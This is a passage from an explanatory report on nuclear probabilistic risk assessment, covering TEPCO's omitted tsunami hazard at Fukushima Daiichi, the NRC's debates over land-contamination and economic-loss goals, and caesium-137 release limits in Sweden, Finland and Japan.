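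The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to an American inquiry into the accident, gives a higher figure of about 10⁻⁶, based on meetings in Tokyo. The committee could not check the figure because nobody had translated the plant's PRAs into English.

These PRAs covered only "internal events", such as broken equipment and operator errors. They left out fires and floods inside the plant, earthquakes, tsunamis, and accidents that affect several reactors at once. Japanese rules did not require more. In 1992 the country's Nuclear Safety Commission declared that the risk was already low enough, and in 2003 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), left PRA to the owners' discretion.

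Even for internal events, the IAEA notes, the risk estimates were at least 100 times lower than the world average for similar reactors, and nobody investigated why. They were low partly because TEPCO's analysts assumed that lost grid power had a 95 percent chance of returning within 30 minutes, and that a reactor without power could draw power from its neighbour.

The invented plant from the first section shows how much such assumptions matter. The accident sequence in which the grid, diesel generators and steam-driven pump all fail contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. If the grid returns in time in 95 percent of cases, the contribution falls to 10⁻⁶. If the neighbouring reactor can supply power in nine out of ten of the remaining cases, it falls to 10⁻⁷. Both assumptions may be reasonable when a storm brings down a power line, but a regional disaster can make both wrong at once.

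### The missing hazard

TEPCO's engineers had designed the plant to withstand a tsunami and had recalculated the tsunami's height several times. But these calculations were separate from the probabilistic risk assessment, so the published core damage frequency did not account for a higher wave. The seawater pumps stood 4 metres above the local sea-level reference, and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above it.

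| Year | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile in 1960, measured at a port 50 km away | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 9.3 in front of Units 1–4; 15.7 at the southern end |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer data on tides and the seabed | 6.1 |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1, with flooding up to 15.5 |

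The original design relied on historical records, which showed no large earthquake off Fukushima and only small tsunamis at the site. The oldest tsunami in those records dates from 1611. By the 3/N rule from the first section, 355 years without a large tsunami support, with 95 percent confidence, only the conclusion that one comes less often than about once in 120 years. A record that short cannot show that a wave comes less than once in 10,000 years, the frequency the IAEA considers typical of an extreme event.

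The 2008 estimate at the southern end almost matched the flooding in 2011, partly by luck. TEPCO's analysts had assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8. The actual earthquake was much larger, and waves from different parts of the fault happened to reach the plant together, a possibility that the standard method did not explicitly include.

### One flood, many failures

Adding tsunamis to the list of initiating events would not have been enough. Analysts would also have had to treat the flood as a common-cause failure of nearly all the backup equipment. The calculation is then short:

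CDF from tsunamis ≈ frequency of tsunamis that flood the buildings × chance that core damage follows

If the second factor is close to 1, the CDF is simply the frequency of the flood, however many generators the plant has.

Floods are especially dangerous because a small rise in water level can suddenly cause much more damage, which engineers call a cliff-edge effect. Equipment that is not watertight has no safety margin once the water reaches it. Plants tend to have more margin against earthquakes. The shaking in 2011 exceeded what Fukushima Daiichi was designed for, but the IAEA credits the plant's robust design with preventing significant consequences from the shaking.

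The flood also affected what operators could do. TEPCO's PRA for Unit 6 put the chance that operators would fail to vent the containment by hand at about 1 in 500, but they had no procedure for venting it without power, compressed air, lighting or working instruments.

One diesel generator survived at Units 5 and 6, and workers used it to supply both reactors. Sharing power between neighbouring units was a sound idea, but the PRA was based on the false assumption that the neighbouring unit would have power.

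TEPCO had seen a generator room flood in 1991, when a corroded pipe in Unit 1's turbine building leaked seawater at 20 cubic metres an hour. From this event, the IAEA's experts infer that floods would disable the generators, batteries and switchgear at least once in 1,000 reactor-years, which would probably lead to core damage. Their estimate seems too confident, because they made it after the accident and the leak reached only one generator room. But if the true frequency were a hundredth of theirs, it would still be about 250 times Unit 1's published core damage frequency.

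### Why TEPCO did not act on its estimate

An internal document handed out at a TEPCO meeting on 10 September 2008 called it "indispensable for us to develop measures against a higher tsunami". The Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant* reports that plaintiffs later cited the document as proof that executives could have foreseen the disaster. TEPCO replied that the 2008 tsunami estimate did not oblige it to act because experts disagreed about how to estimate the kind of earthquake it assumed.

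A government research body thought a large earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, but the Cabinet Office's disaster council decided not to plan for one off Fukushima, where none was on record. The civil engineers' standard method did not include one either. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman says the trial calculation was based on severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

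TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review the question in 2009 and set up a working group on tsunami measures in August 2010. Meanwhile, it raised the seawater pumps to cope with the lower estimates but did nothing about the higher ones. That inaction is the weakest part of its defence, because uncertainty about a hazard can justify more research before building an expensive sea wall but is a poor reason to leave batteries and switchgear unprotected in a basement in the meantime.

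The Japan Atomic Power Company acted sooner at its Tokai Daini plant, further south. After a local government published a higher tsunami scenario in 2007, the company built a 7-metre wall to protect the plant's seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, and the reactor shut down safely.

NISA did not press TEPCO. It knew of the recalculations that used the standard method but never formally reviewed them, although the first had nearly doubled the design tsunami height. In 2006 it had asked owners to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but the tsunami part of the recheck at Fukushima Daiichi was not due until 2016.

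### What the inquiries concluded

The Japanese inquiries mostly blamed organisations. The government's committee found that TEPCO and NISA had not prepared adequately for tsunamis or severe accidents. It noted that workers at TEPCO's nearby Fukushima Daini plant had checked that a replacement source of water worked before switching to it, although they had outside power, which made the task easier. An inquiry by the Diet, Japan's parliament, found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO", as quoted by the International House of Japan (2026). A more complete PRA alone would not have corrected this distortion, since TEPCO could have set the results aside as it did the 2008 estimate.

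The IAEA's experts concluded that the limited probabilistic risk assessments had made TEPCO overconfident, and that a fuller assessment would have revealed the unprotected electrical equipment and the operators' lack of training for severe accidents.

The NRC's Near-Term Task Force reported in July 2011 that a similar sequence of events was "unlikely to occur" in the United States, according to ENR's *NRC Japan Task Force Calls for Nuclear Plant Upgrades*. But the task force described the rules for accidents beyond the design basis as a "patchwork" of requirements and voluntary measures, and wanted a coherent framework that balanced defence in depth with risk assessment. Makhijani (2011), who reviewed the report for an environmental research group, notes that the loss of all alternating-current power, apparently the main technical cause of the meltdowns, was itself a beyond-design-basis event.

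In 2014, a National Academies committee went further and said it considered the traditional design-basis approach clearly inadequate for preventing core melts. Although the Fukushima accident had discredited one set of PRAs, the committee recommended using modern risk assessment more fully in licensing and regulation.

### Does incompleteness make a low frequency meaningless?

A PRA's total includes only the accident sequences that the analysts listed, so a CDF of 10⁻⁸ may understate the plant's risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysts missed a hazard that would damage the core once in 10,000 years. This possibility adds 10⁻⁶ to the mean CDF, and that addition is 26 times the published figure for Unit 1. More precise failure rates for pumps and valves would not reduce it.

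The argument that risk assessments are incomplete is strong against very low figures but weaker against the usual benchmarks. If omitted hazards add 10⁻⁶ to a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, the total rises by only 1 percent. Incompleteness therefore matters most for new reactors whose designers claim frequencies far below 10⁻⁶.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) answer critics on behalf of the NRC. They argue that PRAs do not make predictions, that leaving out a scenario does not mean analysts think it impossible, and that an accident of an unlikely kind does not necessarily prove a PRA wrong. They admit that PRAs reduce incompleteness without eliminating it.

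If Unit 1's figure of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year is read as the total risk of core damage, the accident is strong evidence against it. Suppose someone had been 99.9 percent sure that this figure was right and had allowed a 0.1 percent chance that the total was 10⁻³ a year. Over the 40 years that Unit 1 ran, the chance of core damage would be about 1.6 in a million under the first figure and 4 in 100 under the second. After the accident, that person should consider the second figure about 25 times as likely as the first. TEPCO's figure covered only internal events, so the accident does not strictly contradict it, but for the same reason the figure could never have shown that the plant was safe.

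Defenders of PRA also reply that the fault lay in leaving out external hazards, which analysts knew how to include. American PRAs of the Indian Point and Zion plants had covered them in the early 1980s. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2009), an intergovernmental body, noted that external events might contribute significantly to risk. Dalton (2016) reports that the agency later concluded that the accident had not revealed any unknown initiating events or sequences. However, Japan had no guidelines for a tsunami PRA in March 2011, and TEPCO gave the lack of an established method as a reason for not doing one.

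The IAEA believes that even a basic tsunami PRA would have put the plant above its core damage target of 10⁻⁴ a year. The result would have depended on which estimate of the tsunami hazard the analysts used. In 2006 TEPCO used a trial probabilistic method to estimate the frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres, and obtained 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ a year. Even if every such tsunami had led to core damage, the plant would have met the target comfortably. Geologists, however, had found evidence that large tsunamis were much more frequent. A 2001 study of the Jogan tsunami, which struck the coast north of the plant in 869, estimated that tsunamis on that scale return every 800 to 1,100 years. When TEPCO simulated the Jogan tsunami, the water reached about 9 metres, enough to flood the seawater pumps but just short of the main buildings.

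The plant might therefore have passed or failed a tsunami PRA, but the PRA would have ranked the dangers correctly either way. Even TEPCO's own 2006 figures would have made tsunamis 25 to 250 times more important than all the internal events at Unit 1 combined. An owner who saw that ranking could have moved the switchgear or installed watertight doors without knowing the true frequency of tsunamis. This is the strongest case for PRA after Fukushima, and it matches the Lewis panel's 1978 advice to trust PRA's rankings more than its totals.

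Engineers add safety margins because they cannot list every hazard. A margin can protect against an unknown hazard, but someone still has to decide how large to make it. The Onagawa plant, 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, had an original design tsunami of only 2 to 3 metres, but its owner built the plant at 14.8 metres. In 2011 the water there reached 13.8 metres. TEPCO had also built Fukushima Daiichi with a margin, placing the main buildings almost 7 metres above the design tsunami, but it was not enough.

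### Earthquake and flood assessments since 2011

European regulators responded with "stress tests", which examined how far an earthquake or flood could exceed a plant's design before safety systems failed. Regulators could look for these failure points, called "cliff edges", without estimating how often such events occur. ENSREG (2012), the group of European nuclear regulators, compiled recommendations from the tests, the first of which was for common guidance on natural hazards and safety margins.

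In March 2012 the NRC asked American plant owners to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards using current methods. To get from a new hazard estimate to a CDF, analysts must also work out which equipment would fail and what would follow. The National Academies found that only a few American plants had PRAs that included external floods. In 2016 the NRC's own models covered internal events at every operating reactor but external hazards at only a limited number. Siu and colleagues also consider methods for hazards such as tsunamis less mature than those for internal events.

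Since December 2013, Japan has required reactor owners to carry out and publish a probabilistic risk assessment every five years. For the pressurised-water reactors that have restarted, these assessments cover earthquakes and tsunamis. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting core damage frequencies generally fall between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. These are well above the figures published for Fukushima Daiichi before the accident, although Fukushima Daiichi's reactors were of a different type.

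Narukawa and colleagues still find the new numbers surprisingly low. The average core damage frequency (CDF) from internal events alone is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 11 Japanese reactors, about a tenth of the average for similar American ones. Backup facilities added after the accident may have halved the Japanese CDFs, which is far too little to explain the gap. Japanese analysts also assume lower failure rates for some important components, including diesel generators. The researchers could not calculate how much each factor contributes, but they warn against treating a low CDF as a direct measure of safety. If a probabilistic risk assessment underestimates the risk, an owner can use it to justify leaving the plant as it is. They also found that many of the restarted reactors have higher reported CDFs for internal events now than in 2004, despite the equipment added since then, which suggests the earlier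 estimates were too low.

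## Land contamination and economic loss in goals based on deaths

The Fukushima Daiichi accident forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed almost nobody. The NRC's 1986 quantitative health objectives (QHOs) limit only the risk of death, so a plant could meet both comfortably and still have accidents like this one. The agency has considered a goal for land or property several times but never adopted one.

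### The toll at Fukushima

Radiation from the Fukushima accident caused no early deaths, and *Reevaluating the Current U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Goals* (Mubayi and Youngblood, 2021) adds that no measurable rise in Japanese cancer rates is expected. But *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety* (Bier, Corradini and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 150,000 people still could not return home two years later. Evacuation orders in 2013 covered about 1,150 square kilometres, roughly one and a half times the area of New York City.

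Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, such as the hurried removal of frail patients from hospitals and years in temporary housing. Its count includes some people who lost their homes to the earthquake or tsunami. Bier and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation killed more people than radiation-induced cancer eventually will.

In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the accident at 23.4 trillion yen, then about $160 billion. Around a third is for dismantling the plant. The rest, some $105 billion, is for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, had estimated the cost at 35 to 80 trillion yen, or roughly $320 billion to $730 billion at that year's exchange rate.

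### How such a plant would score

Comparing such accidents with the health objectives requires an estimate of their frequency. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette ranked 216 nuclear accidents and incidents by cost. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they estimate that a fleet of 388 reactors has a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. At a constant rate, this is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ events per reactor-year.

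Suppose a plant has such accidents at the higher frequency. Its risk of prompt death from radiation is zero, because nobody receives a large enough dose. For cancer, suppose everyone within 10 miles receives 5 rem, the most that US guidelines allow over 50 years before recommending relocation. Most evacuees at Fukushima received far less. At the NRC's figure of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per rem, each resident would have a 0.0029 chance of fatal cancer after an accident, and the yearly risk would be:

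3 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0029 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 4 percent of the cancer objective. The plant would reach the limit only if it had an accident like this every 1,450 years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 such plants would have one about every 15 years. Each accident would displace perhaps 150,000 people, and losses outside the plants would average about $7 billion a year.

Mubayi and Youngblood argue that Fukushima-type accidents with evacuation would satisfy the goals whatever their probability. That is not strictly true of the cancer objective, which frequent enough accidents could exceed if every radiation dose carries some risk. But the public would surely force the industry to close long before then.

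### How evacuation changes the count

A Level 3 PRA assumes how many people leave and when. People who leave before the release avoid the cloud, and they avoid the contaminated ground for as long as they stay away. The NRC's *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) explains that after a large release, much of the population's total dose would come from the ground and from food, so the PRA's result depends heavily on the relocation rules. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants assumed that the authorities would move people whose projected dose exceeded 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year.

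Bier and colleagues point out that a plant can be calculated to meet almost any cancer goal if enough people move away. Relocation lowers the calculated risk by avoiding deaths, but that risk doesn't include the loss of homes, jobs and farms.

Relocation also causes deaths. Sparing someone 2 rem lowers their risk of fatal cancer by about 1.2 in 1,000, so relocating them to avoid that dose saves lives only if the move carries a smaller risk of death. At Fukushima, 2,300 deaths among 150,000 displaced people would be about 15 in 1,000. This rate overstates the danger for most people, since the count includes tsunami survivors and most of the dead were old or ill. But it suggests that a hasty evacuation was more dangerous than the radiation for many hospital patients and care home residents.

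The objective for prompt death covers deaths "that might result from reactor accidents", which could include deaths during an evacuation, but in practice analysts count only deaths from radiation. On that basis, the plant's calculated risk was zero. With 15 deaths per 1,000 evacuees and an accident frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, evacuation deaths alone would give a risk of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 90 percent of the limit. This is an upper estimate, because many of the evacuation deaths in Japan came months later and may not qualify as prompt.

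### Proposals before Fukushima

The steering group that evaluated the trial safety goals in 1985 wanted cost-benefit analyses to include economic losses outside the plant. However, it recommended that the goals leave out the non-economic value of lost water bodies, farmland, endangered species, burial grounds and parks, because this value was hard to quantify.

According to the NRC's history, staff reminded the Commission in 1997 that the 1986 policy had no goal for land contamination, and wrote that Chernobyl had shown contamination could be "a major societal impact".

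The staff examined the question thoroughly in their 2000 paper and wrote that a new goal would make clear that contamination mattered to the Commission. But few people outside the agency were asking for one. At a workshop in November 1999, nobody strongly supported revising the policy at all. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, while industry representatives thought the existing policy had served its purpose.

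The staff recommended against a numerical goal because their models predicted contamination poorly at long distances. They instead proposed stating that there should be "no adverse impact on the environment". Taken literally, this was stricter than any numerical goal, since every large release would violate it. Because it set no acceptable frequency for such releases, it could not help anyone decide how much prevention was enough. In 2001 the Commission declined to issue the revised policy.

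### The options paper of 2012

After Fukushima, the staff gave the Commission three options in the NRC's *Consideration of Economic Consequences Within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework* (2012):

| Option | What the staff would do | Extra staff needed per year from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep current practice, with routine updates | None |
| 2 | Improve the guidance for estimating economic losses and apply it more consistently | 3 to 4 |
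| 3 | Explore new rules, a different backfit test or a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals | 5 to 7 |

The staff recommended Option 2. They agreed with the NRC's Near-Term Task Force on Fukushima that the existing approach was "sound", because contamination would be insignificant if plants prevented core damage and releases. An industry speaker took the same view at a Commission briefing that September. The reasoning is correct, but it would also make the health objectives unnecessary, since nobody would die of radiation without a release.

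The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was divided, with the majority supporting Option 3 in *Consideration of Economic Consequences within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework* (2012). The majority wrote that the earliest PRAs had already shown that contamination could be an important part of the risk, but that regulators had concentrated on health. They wanted the Commission to decide how to treat each broad kind of harm before the staff refined their methods, and suggested a risk goal for contaminated land and water as one possibility.

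Sam Armijo signed the letter as chairman, but he, Jack Sieber and Dana Powers dissented from it. They preferred Option 2 because it would be quicker and need fewer staff. They feared that Option 3 would "create a regulatory momentum of its own" and might give property the same weight as health. They also argued that insurance and the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, already dealt with economic losses. But compensation does not prevent accidents, and the Act's insurance scheme then provided only about $13 billion per accident, roughly an eighth of the off-site cost in Japan.

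In March 2013 the Commission chose Option 2. It added that "economic consequences should not be treated as equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection.

This ruling addresses only the paper's most ambitious idea, which was to exempt backfits from the cost test if they protect property. A more modest idea was to let a backfit qualify for the cost test if it would substantially reduce economic harm, even without a substantial gain in safety. A policy statement on property would have been weaker still. The Commission had insisted in 1990 that the safety goals were separate from adequate protection, and a similar goal for land need not have had a higher status.

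### Legal authority, weak models and double counting

The NRC's main duty is to protect health and safety, which is a good reason to rank deaths above property, but that duty does not prevent the agency from setting a goal for property. The Atomic Energy Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, covers danger to "life or property", and the advisory committee's letter confirms that the NRC has discretion to make rules against property damage.

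The objection about models is stronger. Analysts can test the health objectives by modeling only the first 10 miles around a plant, but contamination can spread much further. The length of the simulated accident also matters. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Gap Analysis of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cost-Benefit Regulations* (2014), the 1990 study followed accidents for 24 hours, and the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses of 2012 mostly used 48 hours. At Fukushima Daiichi, Unit 2's steam-driven pump ran for nearly three days before it stopped, so a 48-hour analysis would have missed that reactor's release completely.

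But stopping too early also lowers the estimated number of deaths, and the Commission adopted health objectives despite large uncertainties. The NRC already relies on its models out to 50 miles when it estimates the benefits of new requirements. Those estimates help decide whether owners must spend money, so the models are probably good enough for a nonbinding target.

The double-counting argument is that cost-benefit analysis already includes property damage. The NRC's old price of $1,000 per person-rem covered property damage as well as health. NRC staff defended it by saying that the health risk, valued at that price, was usually large compared with the property damage.

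The Fukushima accident contradicts this. $1,000 in 1983 was worth about $3,000 in 2023. At $3,000 per person-rem, losses of $105 billion would correspond to a dose of 35 million person-rem. Such a dose would cause about 20,000 cancer deaths according to the NRC's risk figure, far more than mainstream estimates for Fukushima.

The NRC now estimates the cost of property damage separately, which removes most of the double counting. An analyst could still count the same harm twice by including both the dose people would receive if they stayed and the cost of moving them away. Consistent assumptions about who leaves would prevent this.

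The advisory committee observed that when the staff evaluate a proposed backfit, they consider economic losses only after finding that it would substantially increase safety or security. The 2014 paper found that they use the safety goals to judge this only for power reactors, and judge it qualitatively for other nuclear facilities. A reactor improvement that would protect a lot of land but save few lives, such as a filtered vent, can therefore be rejected before anyone estimates the value of that land.

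### Counting displaced people

Bier and colleagues propose measuring disruption by the number of people who would have to leave home for at least a year. They modelled accidents at five American sites, using the weather on 24 dates in 2011 and 2012, and counted everyone within 25 miles whose dose would exceed 2 rem in the first year. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile and reflect differences in the weather:

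| Accident | Site A (east coast) | Site B (inland Midwest) | Site C (Midwest lake) | Site D (eastern river) | Site E (inland South) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power lost at once | 30,000–400,000 | 8,000–200,000 | 20–30,000 | 0–60,000 | 0–70 |
| Batteries last several hours | 0–20,000 | 0–10,000 | 0–300 | 0–70,000 | 0–60 |
| With a further failure | 300,000–1,000,000 | 40,000–500,000 | 200–100,000 | 0–80,000 | 0–80 |

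The additional failure is a broken steam generator tube at sites A to C, which have pressurised-water reactors, and the loss of a steam-driven cooling pump at sites D and E. The study left out the worst accidents, in which a broken pipe lets radioactive material bypass the containment.

The health objectives would be about equally hard to meet at these sites, because they limit the average risk per person. A goal for displacement would be much harder to meet at site A than at site E, so it would give companies a reason to build in remote places. The advisory committee had long complained that the cancer objective does not do this. But a goal that counts only people would do little to protect the farmland around site E.

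The count also depends on the 2 rem threshold. If the government raised it, fewer people would have to move and every plant would score better, although the ground would be just as contaminated. A regulator would need both a displacement goal and a cancer goal, because leaving people in place could satisfy the first and moving them could satisfy the second.

### Comparing reactors with hurricanes

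Displacement and the loss of farmland, industry and electricity can all be measured in money and added together. Denning and Mubayi (2017), in *Insights into the Societal Risk of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents*, compare the monetary risk from American reactors with that from hurricanes and other disasters. They plot how often losses exceed each amount, which distinguishes one $100 billion disaster from a hundred $1 billion disasters. For the reactors, they combine results from the 1990 study with new calculations based on more recent estimates of releases. They also discuss a possible numerical objective for the NRC.

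To see how demanding such a goal could be, suppose hurricanes cost the United States an average of $50 billion a year, and the NRC limited the average loss from reactor accidents to 0.1 percent of that, or $50 million a year. If each accident cost $105 billion outside the plant, a fleet of 100 reactors could have one about every 2,100 years, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. This limit is about 1/140 of the frequency at which the plant in the earlier example reached the cancer objective. The frequencies implied by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's estimate would be 2.5 to 6 times the limit.

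The 0.1 percent figure would be as much a judgement here as it was in 1986. The regulator would also have to decide which losses to include. After Fukushima, Japan shut down reactors that the tsunami had not hit, and replacing their electricity was expensive. Including that cost would make a plant's score depend partly on how a future government might react, which engineers cannot change. Some countries instead limit the release of caesium-137, which does not require predicting either the government's reaction or the price of land.

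## Caesium-137 release limits in Finland, Japan and other countries

Finland, Japan, Canada and Sweden treat an accident as unacceptably large if it releases more than 100 terabecquerels (TBq) of caesium-137. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and 100 TBq is about 31 grams of the isotope. Such limits address the long-term loss of land, which the American health objectives do not cover. They also provide a workable definition of a large release, which the NRC gave up looking for in 1993.

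### Why regulators chose this isotope

Caesium escapes easily from overheated fuel, travels far on fine particles and binds to soil. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so about a tenth of it remains after a century, and it determines how long people have to stay away. Iodine-131, on which F. R. Farmer based his line in 1967, largely determines thyroid doses in the first weeks, but it has a half-life of eight days and is almost gone after three months.

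To check a caesium limit, an analyst only has to calculate how much leaves the plant, without modelling the surrounding population.

Caesium releases also seem easier to estimate after an accident. A comparison of major accidents by Hyogo Prefecture, in western Japan, lists three official estimates for Fukushima Daiichi. In the table, the usual estimates for Chernobyl are added:

| Accident and source | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Caesium as a multiple of 100 TBq |
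|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission, 2011 | 130,000 | 11,000 | 110 |
| Fukushima, nuclear regulator NISA, 2012 | 150,000 | 8,200 | 82 |
| Fukushima, plant owner TEPCO, 2012 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chernobyl | About 1,800,000 | About 85,000 | 850 |

The highest estimate of the iodine release from Fukushima is almost four times the lowest, but for caesium the ratio is only 1.3. Both accidents released so much more than 100 TBq of caesium-137 that errors of this size don't affect whether they exceeded the limit.

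### A Swedish filter requirement

The figure of 100 TBq comes from Sweden's 1981 decision, after the Three Mile Island accident, to require filtered vents on reactor containments. The filter had to keep the release below 0.1 percent of the caesium in the core of a reactor producing 1,800 megawatts of heat, the size of each of the two reactors at Barsebäck. *Review of Probabilistic Acceptance Criteria and their Relation to Radiological Acceptance Criteria* (Hellström, 2024), a comparison for the Swedish regulator, treats this as equivalent to 100 TBq of caesium-137 and notes that several other countries seem to have adopted it.

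Sweden applies the limit to each accident separately, as the last step of a ladder for existing plants:

| Frequency of the event per reactor-year | Most caesium-137 it may release (TBq) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² to 1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | 100 |

With each step, the permitted release grows tenfold while the frequency falls a hundredfold. Larger accidents must therefore be more than proportionally rarer, as on Farmer's line but not in the British dose bands. Hellström found no other country with a release limit at every step. However, Sweden's limits on radiation doses are looser than those of the other countries in the comparison.

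The Swedish rules set no frequency below which an accident is too rare to count, so an owner and an inspector could disagree about whether the release from a one-in-a-billion accident must also stay below 100 TBq. Hellström suggests studying such a cut-off.

The regulator sets no limit on the total frequency of core damage or large releases and leaves owners to justify their own criteria. The owners first chose 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁷ for a release above 100 TBq.

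### Finland's limit on the total frequency

In 1991, the Finnish government set a limit of 100 TBq on the release of caesium-137 in a severe accident. The nuclear regulator, STUK, added in its guides that the mean frequency of all releases above this limit must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year and the core damage frequency (CDF) below 10⁻⁵ per year. STUK reissued the guide that covers these calculations, YVL A.7, in 2019 as *Probabilistic risk assessment and risk management of a nuclear power plant*.

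STUK enforces both frequency limits strictly for new plants. For older plants, they are targets that owners should approach through continuing improvements. The two units at Loviisa, which started up in 1977 and 1980, each had a CDF of roughly 10⁻⁵ in their owner's recent analyses, so a strict limit could have put them at risk of closure. Owners must include all hazards and operating states in their analysis and update it every year. STUK reviews the analysis in detail because the results depend on the owner's model.

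A plant exactly at both Finnish limits would have to keep the release below 100 TBq in 95 of every 100 core damage accidents. In its 1987 hierarchy, the American advisory committee asked for 90 in every 100 but did not specify an amount for the release.

The design objectives applied to Olkiluoto 3, a European Pressurised Reactor. Its risk assessment, which included damage to spent fuel in the fuel building, gave a mean CDF of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, about a sixth of the limit. At that frequency, releases could exceed 100 TBq in up to 29 percent of core damage accidents and the plant would still meet the release limit. The calculated frequency of large releases was well below that limit.

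The invented plant from the first section would fail both Finnish limits. Its CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is five times the limit. If all its large releases exceed 100 TBq, their frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is ten times the limit, even though the plant's risk of early death is a tenth of the American objective. A filter that brought nine in ten of these releases below 100 TBq would reduce the frequency of releases above that threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is the Finnish limit, without changing the CDF. This improvement would count fully toward the Finnish release criterion, but the NRC could dismiss it using its screening chart.

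### Japan's provisional goal

Before 2011, a committee of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission proposed that a plant should add no more than 10⁻⁶ a year to a neighbour's risk of early death, and no more than the same amount to the risk of cancer death. From these figures it calculated two targets for plants, a CDF below 10⁻⁴ and a containment failure frequency below 10⁻⁵.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan created after the Fukushima accident, took up these proposals in a memo of 10 April 2013. It argued that the accident had shown the need to limit environmental effects, and that releases above 100 TBq of caesium-137 should occur no more than about once in a million reactor-years, excluding those caused by terrorism. The NRA promised further study. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) still describes the figure as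 interim and calls for a formal policy on safety goals.

Saji (2024), a former nuclear manager at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, criticized the addition in the journal of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. The minutes of NRA meetings partly explain the choice of 100 TBq, but he found no clear basis for the frequency. He argued that nearly every containment failure would release more than 100 TBq, so the NRA had in effect made the old target for containments ten times stricter without deriving the new one from any higher goal. The Fukushima Daiichi accident also does not prove that the old targets were too loose, since the plant may never have met them.

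The last point is sound, because the plant's published frequencies left out tsunamis. The complaint about derivation is weaker, because the old target followed from limits on deaths, and no calculation from deaths could have produced a limit on contaminated land. Saji accepts that land needs protection and wants Japan to state that aim first. One possible aim is to prevent "extensive societal disruption", which a task force of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers proposed in 2012 but the NRC did not adopt.

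### How Japan uses 100 TBq in licensing and in court

In licensing, reviewers apply the 100 TBq limit on caesium releases without the frequency. They assume that a severe accident threatens the containment, and for each of several types of threat, the owner must show that the plant's countermeasures would keep the release below the limit. Ibaraki Prefecture's *Background and Reasoning of the New Regulatory Standards*, an explanation for residents near the Tokai Daini plant, states that the government uses this limit because a smaller release would probably not force neighbours into long-term evacuation, even after allowing for other isotopes.

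An owner cannot pass this test by arguing that the accident is unlikely, but the result still depends on which threats the reviewers assume and whether the countermeasures would work. Countermeasures can be hard to carry out during an accident, as at Fukushima Daiichi, where operators had trouble even opening valves.

The government also argues that if the Fukushima release had been a hundredth as large, radiation levels in most of the affected area would have been at most 0.2 microsieverts an hour, which is about 1.8 millisieverts a year for someone who never goes indoors. But the wind carried most of Fukushima's caesium out over the Pacific. A release of 100 TBq that blew inland could contaminate much more land than this comparison suggests.

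Nobody rules on whether a plant meets the frequency limit of one in a million. According to Zheng and colleagues, the NRA mainly comments on the owners' five-yearly risk assessments and does not verify them independently. Based on the published figures, the goal would often be easy to meet. Narukawa and colleagues list a CDF of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ from internal events at Takahama 3 and 4, so these accidents would stay within the limit even if all of them released more than 100 TBq. At Genkai 3 and 4, the CDF is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, so at least 77 percent of such accidents would have to release less than 100 TBq. These figures do not include the additional risk from earthquakes and tsunamis.

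Japanese courts tend to ask different questions. In November 2025 a branch of the Nagoya High Court refused to stop five ageing reactors at Mihama and Takahama. Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Injunctions against Mihama, Takahama Nuclear Reactors* (2025) reports that the presiding judge found the residents had shown only "abstract risks" and no "specific danger". According to the published decision in an appeal over the four Takahama reactors, the residents cited a Supreme Court ruling on the Ikata plant. That ruling requires the authorities to show first that their review standards and reasoning were not unreasonable. The licensing test could matter under the ruling because it is one of those standards. It is much harder for residents to use a frequency goal that the NRA never made a requirement.

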